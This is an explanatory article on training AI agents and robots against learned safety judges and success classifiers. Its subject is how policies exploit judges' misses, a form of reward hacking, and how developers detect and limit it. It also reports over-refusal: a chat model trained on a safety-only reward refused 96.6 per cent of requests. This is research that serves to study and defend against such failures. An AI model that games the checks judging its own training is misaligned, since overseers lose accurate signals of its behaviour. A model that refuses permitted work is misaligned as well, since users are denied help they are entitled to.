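# Learned safety classifiers as the judge of an agent's own training

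## What it means to train an agent against a learned safety judge

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. When the aim is safety, developers often take some or all of the reward from a learned safety judge, a second model trained to recognise harm, failure or cheating. The agent gets better at producing whatever the judge approves, including harmful outputs that the judge approves by mistake.

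An agent's policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy turns the heater on or off at random. Over many attempts, it becomes more likely to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because those choices brought reward. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is usually the whole response, which receives a single reward.

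A thermostat's reward can be computed from a thermometer reading, but no comparable measurement shows whether a response is harmful. A list of dangerous drug combinations can protect one reader and help another cause harm, and a word filter that flagged the list would also flag a pharmacist's leaflet. Lambert notes that nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots in general. Developers therefore train a reward model on people's preferences between responses and train the policy to maximize that model's score.

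People can often tell a harmful response from a harmless one, but not fast enough to score every response during training. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small chat models against a commercial harm classifier. Each run had 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, for a total of 76,800 responses. A person who spent one minute on each would need 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. The responses also can't be labeled in advance, because the current policy generates them at each step. So people label a much smaller set of responses, often written by other models, and a judge trained on those labels scores the responses during training.

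Judges take several forms. A harm classifier returns a label or a probability, and a cost model returns a score for how harmful a response is. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the policy's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while producing a response. A general language model can also be the judge if it is given written grading instructions. In robotics, the judge may be a network that determines from camera images whether the robot has finished its job, or one that estimates future danger.

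### How a verdict reaches the policy

The most direct method uses the classifier's verdict as the reward. Lee and colleagues' basic reward was r = 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability that the response is harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open safety classifiers, reports a cruder version in which the Qwen3-4B chat model earned 1 if the classifier labelled its response (and its reasoning, if any) safe, and 0 otherwise. With reasoning switched off, the share of responses that WildGuard, a different safety classifier, judged safe rose from 64.7 to 100 per cent. The refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 per cent.

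The reward in that run failed because it measured only safety, and a refusal is safe. The judge may have made no mistakes, and a more accurate one would not have helped. The Qwen3Guard developers then tried a reward that also included helpfulness, scored by a separate model, and that capped the score at −10 for a response labelled unsafe and −5 for a refusal. With this reward, WildGuard classified 98.1 per cent of responses as safe and 5.3 per cent as refusals.

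Usually the agent has a task to do as well, and the verdict enters as a charge against the reward for doing it:

r = task reward − λ × cost

Here the judge scores harm, and λ is the weight the developers give that score. Suppose an unsafe shortcut earns 3 points, the penalty when it is detected is 2 points, and the judge detects it nine times in ten. The shortcut still earns 1.2 points on average, so the policy will keep taking it if honest attempts usually fail. Some methods limit the total harm score instead of fixing λ. They raise λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lower it once the policy complies. λ is then a Lagrange multiplier, and both chatbot and robot training use this method. Harm that the judge scores at zero does not count toward the limit.

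Developers can also use a judge earlier, to label training data. The judge might mark each response as honest or deceptive, or pick the better of two, and the developers then train a reward model or the policy itself on those labels. The judge may never run again after that, but the bad responses it missed stay in the data as examples of good conduct.

The verdict can also act as a filter. In rejection sampling, which Lambert calls the most basic technique of its kind, the policy writes several candidate responses, a reward model scores them, and only the best are used for further training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) treats dropping a flagged sample as an alternative to penalizing it. A penalty trains the policy away from the flagged behaviour, whereas a dropped sample contributes nothing to training.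 In both cases, any cheating the judge fails to flag stays in the training data with its full task reward.

Several recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, to turn these rewards into changes in the policy. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. If the judge wrongly gives one response in eight a reward of 1 and correctly gives the rest 0, the wrongly approved response scores about two and a half standard deviations above the average, which pushes the policy strongly toward it.

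Most such training also includes a KL penalty, with a weight usually written β, for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the policy as it was before this stage. The penalty is largest where the policy favours responses that the reference model would almost never write. A large β therefore keeps the policy's outputs similar to the reference model's, but it slows all learning, including useful learning.

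### Misses, false alarms and calibration

A miss is an unsafe or wrong output that the judge passes. A false alarm is an acceptable output that the judge rejects. The detection rate is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge catches. In the literature, "false positive" can mean either error. It means a miss in papers on judges of correctness, where the judge has wrongly returned "correct", and a false alarm in papers on harm detection.

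When the judge misses a harmful answer during training, the agent is rewarded for it, while a false alarm penalizes an acceptable answer. Enough false alarms can lead the agent to over-refuse, meaning it rejects harmless requests. Lambert recalls chat models in 2023 that would not explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. He attributes this partly to training and partly to the instructions developers gave the deployed models.

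Many judges return a probability that a response is harmful, and the developers choose the threshold above which it counts as a verdict of harm. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often responses are actually harmful, but a calibrated judge can still miss harmful responses. Suppose a judge gives each of 1,000 responses a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, and 50 of them are. The judge is perfectly calibrated on this set, yet with a threshold of 50 per cent it misses all 50.

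A policy can learn to exploit those 50 only if they have something in common. If all of them are instructions written as fiction, for example, it can learn to write fiction. Wong and colleagues constructed judges whose errors have no pattern, by flipping correct labels at random, and call them unhackable. Trained judges tend to go wrong on particular phrasings, formats and subjects, so a policy could exploit a pattern that average accuracy does not show.

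### Starting errors, drift and exploitation

A judge that passes harmful outputs late in training may have made the same errors from the beginning, and the policy may be producing no more of those outputs than it did then. Training did not cause these starting errors, and in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) subtracted them. They trained a small language model against judges of mathematical answers and tracked, for each known trick, the share of outputs that used the trick, were wrong, and won the judge's approval. They counted a trick as exploited only when that share was at least 5 percentage points above its value before training in two consecutive evaluations.

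Drift is a change in a fixed judge's calibration or detection rate that occurs because the policy now produces different outputs. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) gives an example from driving, in which a learned critic chose between a policy's proposals. The critic was reliable on the data it was fitted to but became less reliable as the policy and the data shifted. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.164 to 0.383 in Boston, where its choices were worse than the policy's own. Drift is common enough that *DeepSeekMath* includes a remedy for it. Because an old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current policy, the developers kept training it on the policy's new outputs, mixed with 10 per cent historical data.

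Drift can make a judge less accurate even when the policy gains nothing from the judge's mistakes. For example, a policy rewarded for brevity will write shorter answers, and a judge trained on long ones may be less accurate on them, erring in either direction. Exploitation occurs when the judge's mistakes are rewarded, so that training raises the judge's score by producing more of the outputs that the judge gets wrong. The policy doesn't need to know about the judge or intend to deceive it. The judge scores some of the policy's responses too high, and the next update makes those responses more common.

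A related term is over-optimization, where the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy may score just as well with the judge on new prompts. Because the score no longer tracks true quality, testing on new prompts with the same judge will not reveal the problem.

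### An example with 1,000 responses

An example with invented numbers helps show the difference between drift and exploitation. A policy writes 1,000 responses, of which 100 contain harm of type A and 10 contain harm of type B. The judge catches 95 per cent of type A but only 20 per cent of type B, so it flags 95 responses of type A and 2 of type B. In total, it detects 97 of the 110 harmful responses, or 88 per cent, and misses 13.

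The developers now train the policy against this judge, keeping the judge fixed. Type A nearly disappears because almost every instance reduces the reward. Type B reduces the reward only a little, and it might become more or less common.

| Per 1,000 responses | Before training | After, if B shrinks | After, if B grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm B | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| All harmful responses | 110 | 13 | 35 |
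| Flagged by the judge | 97 | about 6 | about 11 |
| Missed by the judge | 13 | about 7 | about 24 |
| Detection rate | 88% | 49% | 31% |

In the middle column, the detection rate has dropped by almost half, but there are also fewer misses and less harm of both types. The judge catches a smaller share of the harm because training has already removed most of what it could catch. Lee and colleagues call this outcome "concentration". The right-hand column shows exploitation, where harm B has tripled and the number of misses has nearly doubled. Lee and colleagues call exploitation "escape" when their classifier passes the growing harm with high confidence.

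The detection rate falls in both outcomes, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The number of misses could be, but the developers don't have that number, because a miss is by definition something their judge did not report. They have only the count of flags, which falls from 97 to 6 in one case and to 11 in the other, and either drop would look like success. Even the total amount of harm, if they could measure it, would be down by two thirds in the exploited run. A developer who cared mainly about total harm might reasonably accept that trade, but one who cared about B, perhaps because B is more dangerous, would not.

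Someone therefore has to count the misses another way. Human audits are the obvious choice, but they take the hours already described. A reference judge takes less human time. It is a second judge whose scores are used only for measurement, never for the reward. Reference judges also make errors, and two of them can give quite different results for the same model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* used two to score the model trained on the reward with several parts. WildGuard rated 98.1 per cent of responses safe, while a large language model acting as judge rated 86.5 per cent safe. If a reference judge is also poor at catching B, it will miss most of the increase in the right-hand column.

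### Reward hacking

The broad name for earning reward through a flaw in the reward, and not by doing the intended task, is reward hacking. Exploiting a judge's misses is one kind. The blanket refusals of Qwen3-4B were arguably another, although there the flaw was an omission. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition in 2022. It concerns a pair of reward functions, one of which can be the proxy that training uses and the other the true reward that the developers care about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, that is, if some policies π and π′ exist for which

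J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is a policy's expected total reward under the proxy and J₂ the same under the true reward. Moving from π to π′ looks like progress and is a step back.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. The owner's ranking is the reverse, so the proxy and the owner's true reward form a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

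The judge in the 1,000-response example fails this test. The policy in the middle column, π, produces 5 cases of A and 8 of B. Suppose another policy, π′, produces no A and 30 cases of B. The judge flags on average about 6.4 responses from π and 6 from π′, so π′ earns the higher score even though it produces 30 harmful responses and π produces 13.

Even a better judge could be hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The argument is short if a policy may flip a coin at the outset and stick with the result. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both, and a weighted coin can mix the two. Any third policy matches some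 mixture in value under the proxy and some mixture under the true reward. If those mixtures have different weights, a mixture with a weight halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. So the weights must agree for every policy, and then the two rewards rank all policies alike. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but this probably helps developers little because reinforcement learning adjusts probabilities continuously.

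No learned judge will rank every policy as the true reward does, so all of them are hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, and the definition cannot separate a good judge from a bad one. They concede that it is "arguably too strict" and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts any two policies that the judge and the true reward rank in opposite orders, even if training would never come near either of them. It also counts harmless reversals, where the judge gives a low score to some elaborate behaviour that would in fact be excellent.

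A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), takes the starting point of training into account. It considers a proxy whose reward correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A talk about that work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, reports that the definition captured reward hacking in five realistic environments, including RLHF (training on a reward model of human preferences). The talk also describes how training can provably raise the true reward, without access to it, by adding a term that keeps the policy close to the base policy. The later definition fits a learned judge better because the judge's test results before training are evidence about outputs like those in the test set, and that evidence weakens as the policy moves away from writing such outputs.

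## Robots rewarded by a classifier that recognises success

The classifiers in this section judge whether a robot has done its task, not whether it has acted safely. They are relevant because robotics researchers saw robots exploit their classifiers early on and had tried two remedies by 2019. A miss here is a failed attempt that the classifier scores as a success.

### A reward computed from camera images

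Suppose a robot arm has to push a mug onto a coaster, and its only sensor is a camera. To write a reward by hand, a programmer would need software that finds the mug and the coaster in every image. It is easier to photograph the finished task, add some photographs of failure, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe a convenient form for the reward:

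r(s) = log p(success | s)

Here s is the state, in this case a camera image, and p is the classifier's probability. The reward is 0 when the classifier gives success a probability of 100 per cent, about −0.7 at 50 per cent and −4.6 at 1 per cent. It often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the robot some guidance before its first success.

The photographs of failure are the weak point, because a robot can fail in far more ways than anyone will photograph. If every failure photograph shows the arm away from the coaster, a classifier can tell success from failure in the photographs by the arm's position alone. The robot could then earn full reward by holding its arm over the coaster and leaving the mug where it was. A robot moving at random would rarely do this for long, but one trained on the classifier's score could learn to. Singh and colleagues conclude that only a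 set of failures covering the whole state space would prevent this.

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) tested a fixed classifier of this kind in simulation. Its examples of failure came from a robot that moved at random. In one task, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. When the ant was rewarded for reaching the goal at any moment, it finished on average 3.9 metres from the goal, farther away than it had started.

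### Counting the robot's own states as failures

Fu and colleagues' remedy, variational inverse control with events (VICE), needs examples of success only. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Retrain the classifier to separate the success examples from those states, all of which count as failures.
3. Update the policy against the retrained classifier.

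If the arm has learned to hover over the coaster, the next round's failures are full of hovering. The classifier learns to score those images low, and hovering stops paying. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, compare the process to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In VICE the policy plays the part of the forger. (Safe RLHF, a chatbot method covered later, also refreshes its cost model between rounds.)

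With VICE, the ant finished 0.6 metres from its goal. In a task where a simulated arm pushed a cylinder, the average final distance fell from 0.25 to about 0.1. VICE needed many examples: 500 success states for the ant and 10,000 for the arm.

This is only indirect evidence about exploitation, since Fu and colleagues measured distance to the goal and not how often the classifier was fooled. A reward can also fail by giving too little guidance. On both tasks VICE beat a reward computed from the true position, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. No policy can exploit that reward, but it provides no guidance towards the goal. Some of VICE's advantage over the fixed classifier may have come from better guidance rather than from being fooled less often.

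### When the robot starts to succeed

Labelling every state the robot visits as a failure is correct only while the robot always fails. Once it starts to succeed, its successes are labelled as failures too.

In principle, a classifier trained to tell success examples from the states a robot visits can still rank success above failure when some of the visited states are successes. With equal numbers of examples and visited states, the best possible classifier gives a state the probability e / (e + v) of being a success example, where e is the state's share of the examples and v its share of the visited states. Suppose, to simplify, that success always looks the same and makes up a share q of the visited states. Success then scores 1 / (1 + q), which is 0.99 when q is 1 per cent, 0.67 when q is 50 per cent and 0.5 when every visited state is a success. Failures that never appear among the examples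 score 0, so success still scores higher.

VICE also builds the policy's own action probability, π(a | s), into the classifier:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The reward comes from the learned function f. When the classifier can no longer tell the policy's behaviour from the examples, its output D is one half everywhere, but f can still differ between good and bad states. In theory, f ends up equal to log p(success).

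A real network trained on a limited set of examples may do worse. Once the robot's successes resemble the examples, the network can reduce its training error only by picking up incidental differences, such as the lighting, and a success may then score as low as a failure. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured this effect in a simple grid world where an agent follows written instructions. They used a method closely related to VICE, but with an expert's whole demonstrations as the positive examples. The standard version solved none of the four levels. When they used the true reward to remove successful episodes from the negative examples, without showing that reward to the agent, the agent learned from at most a tenth of the experience.

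That filter is only a diagnostic, because a developer who had the true reward wouldn't need a classifier. As a practical alternative, Żołna and colleagues pair each episode with the wrong instruction, so that it is almost certainly a failure. This removes the mislabelled successes, but the classifier never trains on the agent's attempts at the right instruction. They warn that the agent could exploit the resulting errors, which brings back some of the risk that adversarial training was meant to remove. They added more classifiers to discourage this.

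Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, keep the policy's states but treat them as an unlabelled mixture of success and failure. If a share η of them are successes, then

(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on all visited states − η × loss on successes

Each loss here is the classifier's average error when every state in the group is labelled "failure", and the success examples are used in place of the policy's own successes. The subtraction cancels the classifier's penalty for recognising a real success. The method requires a value for η, which rises as the policy improves. In the paper's experiments, the method beat a strong adversarial baseline by a large margin, but the later *MURAL* (2021) still used VICE's labels.

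### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

Singh and colleagues instead had a person label some of the images. At fixed intervals, their system picks the image with the highest predicted chance of success since the last query, and the person labels it a success or a failure. They also tried picking the images about which the classifier was least certain, a common choice when labels are hard to get, but this worked less well. They wanted to stop the policy from exploiting the classifier's mistakes, and it can exploit a failure only if the classifier gives it a high score.

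They also combined the queries with VICE. An answer of "failure" changes nothing, because VICE already counts every visited state as a failure, but an answer of "success" adds the image to the success examples. The person's labels therefore offset VICE's counting of real successes as failures, while VICE itself handles the actual failures.

They tested the methods on a real robot arm with 80 success images per task and between 90 minutes and 4 hours of training.

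| Task | Queries | VICE with queries | Queries alone | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Each success rate comes from 10 trials, and only the combination worked on every task. The person had little to do, labelling just 75 states, or about one in 250, during the 19,000-step bookshelf run. The fixed classifier's success rates of zero are weaker evidence of exploitation than they look, because a reward based on true success also failed in most runs on two of the team's three simulated tasks.

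### Frozen classifiers in current practice

Adversarial refreshing did not become standard. SERL, a software package for training real robots, offers both VICE and an ordinary classifier. Its developers used the ordinary classifier for the two tasks that needed a reward from images, routing a cable and moving an object between bins, and the trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Training began with 20 human demonstrations, and half of every training batch came from earlier data such as these demonstrations. This probably kept the robot near states the classifier had seen.

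Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, also freeze the classifier and focus on its training set. For each of four assembly tasks, an operator steered the robot through short runs and held down a button while the task was complete. This gave about 1,500 positive images and 3,000 negative ones. Many negatives were deliberately hard, such as images of a memory module only partly inserted, sitting crookedly or touching the wrong slot. The robot received a reward of 1 when the classifier's probability of success exceeded 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The final policies succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of trials.

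Johannsmeier and Narang say that the hard negatives reduce false positives, but give no rate. Their setting was also favourable, because the robot already held the part, the cameras were on its wrist, and an operator took over whenever the policy went wrong. The robot could fail in so few ways that a person could photograph most of them in advance.

A frozen classifier can still make mistakes when the surroundings change. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the scene twice during training and compared a frozen classifier with one that they kept updating. For the updates, they labelled frames as positive only if a person had confirmed them as successes, and provisionally labelled all others as negative, even those the classifier had rewarded. The classifier's own judgements therefore never supplied positive labels. They deployed an update only if its balanced accuracy (the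 average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) exceeded 92 per cent on held-out frames.

In a candy-pushing task, the updated classifier ended at about 96 per cent balanced accuracy and the frozen one at 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. In a harder task, stowing a medicine box, the figures were 91 and 40 per cent. These figures measure agreement with the person's confirmations, so a success that nobody confirmed counts as a failure. The test frames could also include frames used for training. The robot's success rate is a better guide. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93 per cent of candy trials and 73 per cent of box trials, compared with 70 and 47 per cent without the updates.

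### Counting false successes

Few robotics papers report how often a classifier passes failures by the policy it is training. *GroundedDream* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned simulation, comes close. Its classifier judged 468 of 500 trajectories correctly. It rejected 8 of the 276 real successes, which implies that it passed 24 of the 224 failures, or 11 per cent. It therefore overestimated the success rate, at 58.4 per cent instead of 55.2. This is a single count, so it can't show whether training made such errors more common.

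*Robometer* (2026) reports that RoboReward, a general-purpose model that scores robot videos, often gave full marks when the robot handled the wrong object in a cluttered scene. A policy trained on those scores often dropped the corn into a dish rack instead of the pot.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct measurement in *CriticHack*. They trained simulated robots against frozen reward models, including the one introduced in *Robometer*, and used the simulator's record of each object to check what had happened. In one task the robot had to open the middle of several drawers. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts, and in 14.1 per cent it failed but opened the upper drawer further. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of upper-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised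 them by 13.9 and 1.6 points respectively. On a physical robot, the Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, up from 8.3 per cent before training.

This is exploitation, and a developer could easily overlook it. Success rose and total failures fell, as in the example of 1,000 responses, while one kind of failure grew by three quarters. Robometer also looked accurate overall, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but this fell to 54 per cent when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because in most failures the robot achieved nothing, which was easy to recognise.

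The growth follows from how training with a KL penalty works. Under a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Wrong-drawer attempts therefore became more common along with successes, even though they scored slightly lower, and both replaced attempts that achieved nothing.

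Developers can check this condition before training by running the initial policy a few hundred times, labelling the outcomes and comparing average scores. The check was correct in all nine of Luo, Xu and colleagues' studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. In a cube-stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training in that arrangement raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent, while in the other two that share fell to zero.

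A stronger KL penalty only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures. Changing the images given to the reward model worked. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object that the instruction had not named to its starting position in the simulator, rendered the scene again, and gave the new images to the same reward model. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have achieved nothing. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points and success by 14.1, about the same as with the true completion signal. The method needs no human labels, but it does need a simulator that can put the objects back.

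## Robots constrained by a learned estimate of future danger

Robotics researchers train a cost critic, or safety critic, to estimate how much harm will follow if a robot takes a proposed action in its current state. They need this estimate because a success classifier scores only what the robot has already done, which is too late to prevent harm such as a toppled tower.

### A limit on total cost

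The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the chances that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the total. The policy should

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] while keeping E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, E is the average over many episodes, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can stay within it and still sometimes fail badly. If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step has a cost of 0, the average undiscounted total is the probability of failure. A limit of 0.03 then allows an average of three failures per 100 episodes.

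Nobody knows an episode's total cost until it ends, but a critic can learn to predict it from a recursion, which Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, use in this form:

Q_C(s, a) = c + γ E[Q_C(s′, a′)]

The expected cost of taking action a in state s is the cost of this step plus the discounted cost expected from the next state s′, where the policy will take action a′. Suppose a walking robot has tipped so far that it will certainly fall on its next step. Any action there has an expected cost of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an earlier action that leads to this state half the time, and otherwise to safety, has an expected cost of 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5. The critic thus learns to predict falls from further and further ahead. Discounting also lowers the expected cost of distant falls, so a certain fall 100 steps away has an expected cost of only 0.37.

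The critic's accuracy depends partly on the source of the cost c. A simulator records exactly whether a block has toppled, and a contact sensor on a real robot is nearly as accurate. When the cost is correct, the critic can err only in its forecast. If the cost is instead a classifier's label for a camera image, every failure the classifier misses enters the recursion as a zero. More experience will not correct this, because the critic learns to predict the classifier's labels, including the wrong ones. Most research on cost critics uses simulated costs, and the next few results concern only forecasting errors.

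### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions, each with a true risk of 0.10. The critic's estimates are right on average for each action but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the robot takes the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.02, but the robot will still fail one time in ten. The bias comes from choosing the minimum, because the lowest of ten estimates usually has a large downward error. With 100 such actions, the lowest estimate would average less than zero.

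A threshold has the same weakness. If the developers allow only actions with an estimated risk of at most 0.05, none of the ten should qualify, but at least one will pass 82 per cent of the time.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, state the general rule. If ε is noise that averages zero, then

E[min(Q_C + ε)] ≤ min Q_C

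Some methods use this minimum in the recursion, so a low estimate for one action also lowers the estimates for the actions that lead to it. Others don't compute a minimum but train the policy to reduce its estimated cost, which also moves it toward actions whose cost is underestimated. Gao and colleagues checked two standard methods by comparing each critic's estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost in every environment shown.

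Critics that estimate reward have the opposite bias, since the policy seeks out actions whose reward they overestimate. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, argue that these errors do less damage than errors in cost estimates. To maximize reward, a policy only has to rank actions correctly, and an equal error in every estimate doesn't change the ranking. But cost estimates have to be compared with a fixed limit, so an equal error in all of them can make a violation look like compliance.

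Unlike a frozen judge, a critic that keeps learning can correct itself after underestimating an action's danger. When the robot tries the action and fails, the failure enters the critic's training data. This correction requires a failure, which is acceptable in a simulator but may be very expensive on a physical robot.

### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tried to reduce the number of failures during learning by making the critic overestimate risk. They assumed only that the environment reports a 1 for a catastrophic failure and a 0 otherwise. Their critic minimizes

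½ × squared error in the recursion + α × (average Q_C of recorded actions − average Q_C of the policy's actions)

Minimizing the second term, which is new, raises the risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. These effects cancel if the policy still acts as it did when the data were collected. If it now favours actions that are rare in the data, the estimates for those actions rise. The extra caution therefore applies mainly where the critic has the least evidence. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers reward estimates for such actions when learning from a fixed dataset.

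The critic influences the robot in two ways. Its estimate enters the policy's training as a charge, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and it can also veto individual actions. The policy proposes an action, and the robot carries it out only if Q_C is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure and V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ at 0.99, χ at 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the critic vetoes the action, the policy proposes another. When recent failures exceed χ, the threshold is negative and no action with a positive estimate can pass. To keep the robot from freezing, the program stops after 100 proposals and takes the one with the lowest estimate.

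This last rule has the same problem as the ten-action case, but with up to 100 actions. A neural network's errors on similar actions are correlated, so the bias should be smaller than independent errors would produce, but the conservative term still has to outweigh it.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car crossed a maze with traps and failed after 25 time steps in the traps. In two others, a robot arm pushed a block across a table and failed if the block toppled in one task or left a marked area in the other. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk as fast as possible without falling. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the same method with a penalty of 10 for each failure, a standard constrained method called constrained policy optimization (CPO), and a safety critic made of 20 networks without the conservative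 term.

The conservative critic cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the 20-network critic also eventually came close to zero failures, but the conservative critic got there much sooner, so its main benefit was fewer accidents during learning. It is less clear how much the amount of overestimation contributed. Performance was nearly the same with α set to 0.05, 0.5 or 5, which makes the method easy to tune but is surprising if the size of the conservative term matters.

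Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability of failure after each policy update. To keep that limit below χ in the worst case, the critic's average overestimate must exceed

2√(2δ) γ / (1 − γ)

where δ is the largest KL divergence allowed between successive policies. With the values from the experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 28. The critic's output cannot exceed 1, so the worst-case guarantee does not apply to the robots they actually trained, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

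In those experiments, the robots often failed at the start, even when χ was zero, because the critic had not yet learned to recognize failure. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, 1,000 steps that people had marked in advance as safe or unsafe reduced the early failures considerably.

### What caution costs

If α is very large, the critic overestimates every risk and no action passes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mention this as a practical reason for stopping after 100 proposals. Smaller overestimates are harder to notice, because the robot doesn't try the actions it rejects and so doesn't find out which of them were safe.

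In *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023), a planner simulates many possible sequences of actions and drops any whose total cost, as estimated by a learned critic, exceeds a limit. If the critic underestimates a cost, the agent may follow that sequence in a detailed simulator and break the limit. That run is then added to the training data, and the next critic should estimate a higher cost for it. If the critic overestimates a cost, the planner drops the sequence, so the agent gathers no evidence against the estimate. Repeated training therefore removes underestimates but tends to leave overestimates in place. Parthasarathy and colleagues accept this and describe the likely result as safe but potentially conservative.

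In tests, the new planner was less conservative than the older one. A simulated rover had to collect good rocks, and each sensor check of a rock counted towards a limit. On a 7 by 7 grid with eight rocks, the new planner earned 11.0 points, against 9.83 for the older one, and exceeded the limit less often. Its critic still depended on the simulator used to train it. When that simulator exaggerated the sensor's accuracy by up to 32.5 per cent, the critic relied too heavily on the sensor, and the rover exceeded its limit more often than with a smaller exaggeration.

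A simpler remedy is to add a fixed amount to every cost. Gao and colleagues tried constants of 3, 5 and 15. All three reduced performance, and 5 led to more frequent violations than 3. A fixed amount does not change which action looks safest, so the robot can still pick the action whose cost is most underestimated.

Gao and colleagues' own method adds cost only near known danger, so it works only for hazards that the robot has already met. It stores unsafe states from the previous round of training and compares each new state with the ten most similar of them. The closer the match, the larger the added cost. When the critic starts to overestimate, a correction based on recent episodes reduces the added cost. The gap between estimated and true cost shrank toward zero, and in four simulated running tasks the policies stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

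Guo and colleagues instead use disagreement among several critics. They train an ensemble and replace the single estimate with an upper bound:

upper bound = mean estimate + k × standard deviation of the estimates

In the ten-action example, five critics with independent errors and k = 1 would bring the lowest bound to roughly 0.10, about the true risk. The correction depends on that independence, because if none of the critics was trained on a certain hazard, they may all rate it as safe, and the standard deviation will be small.

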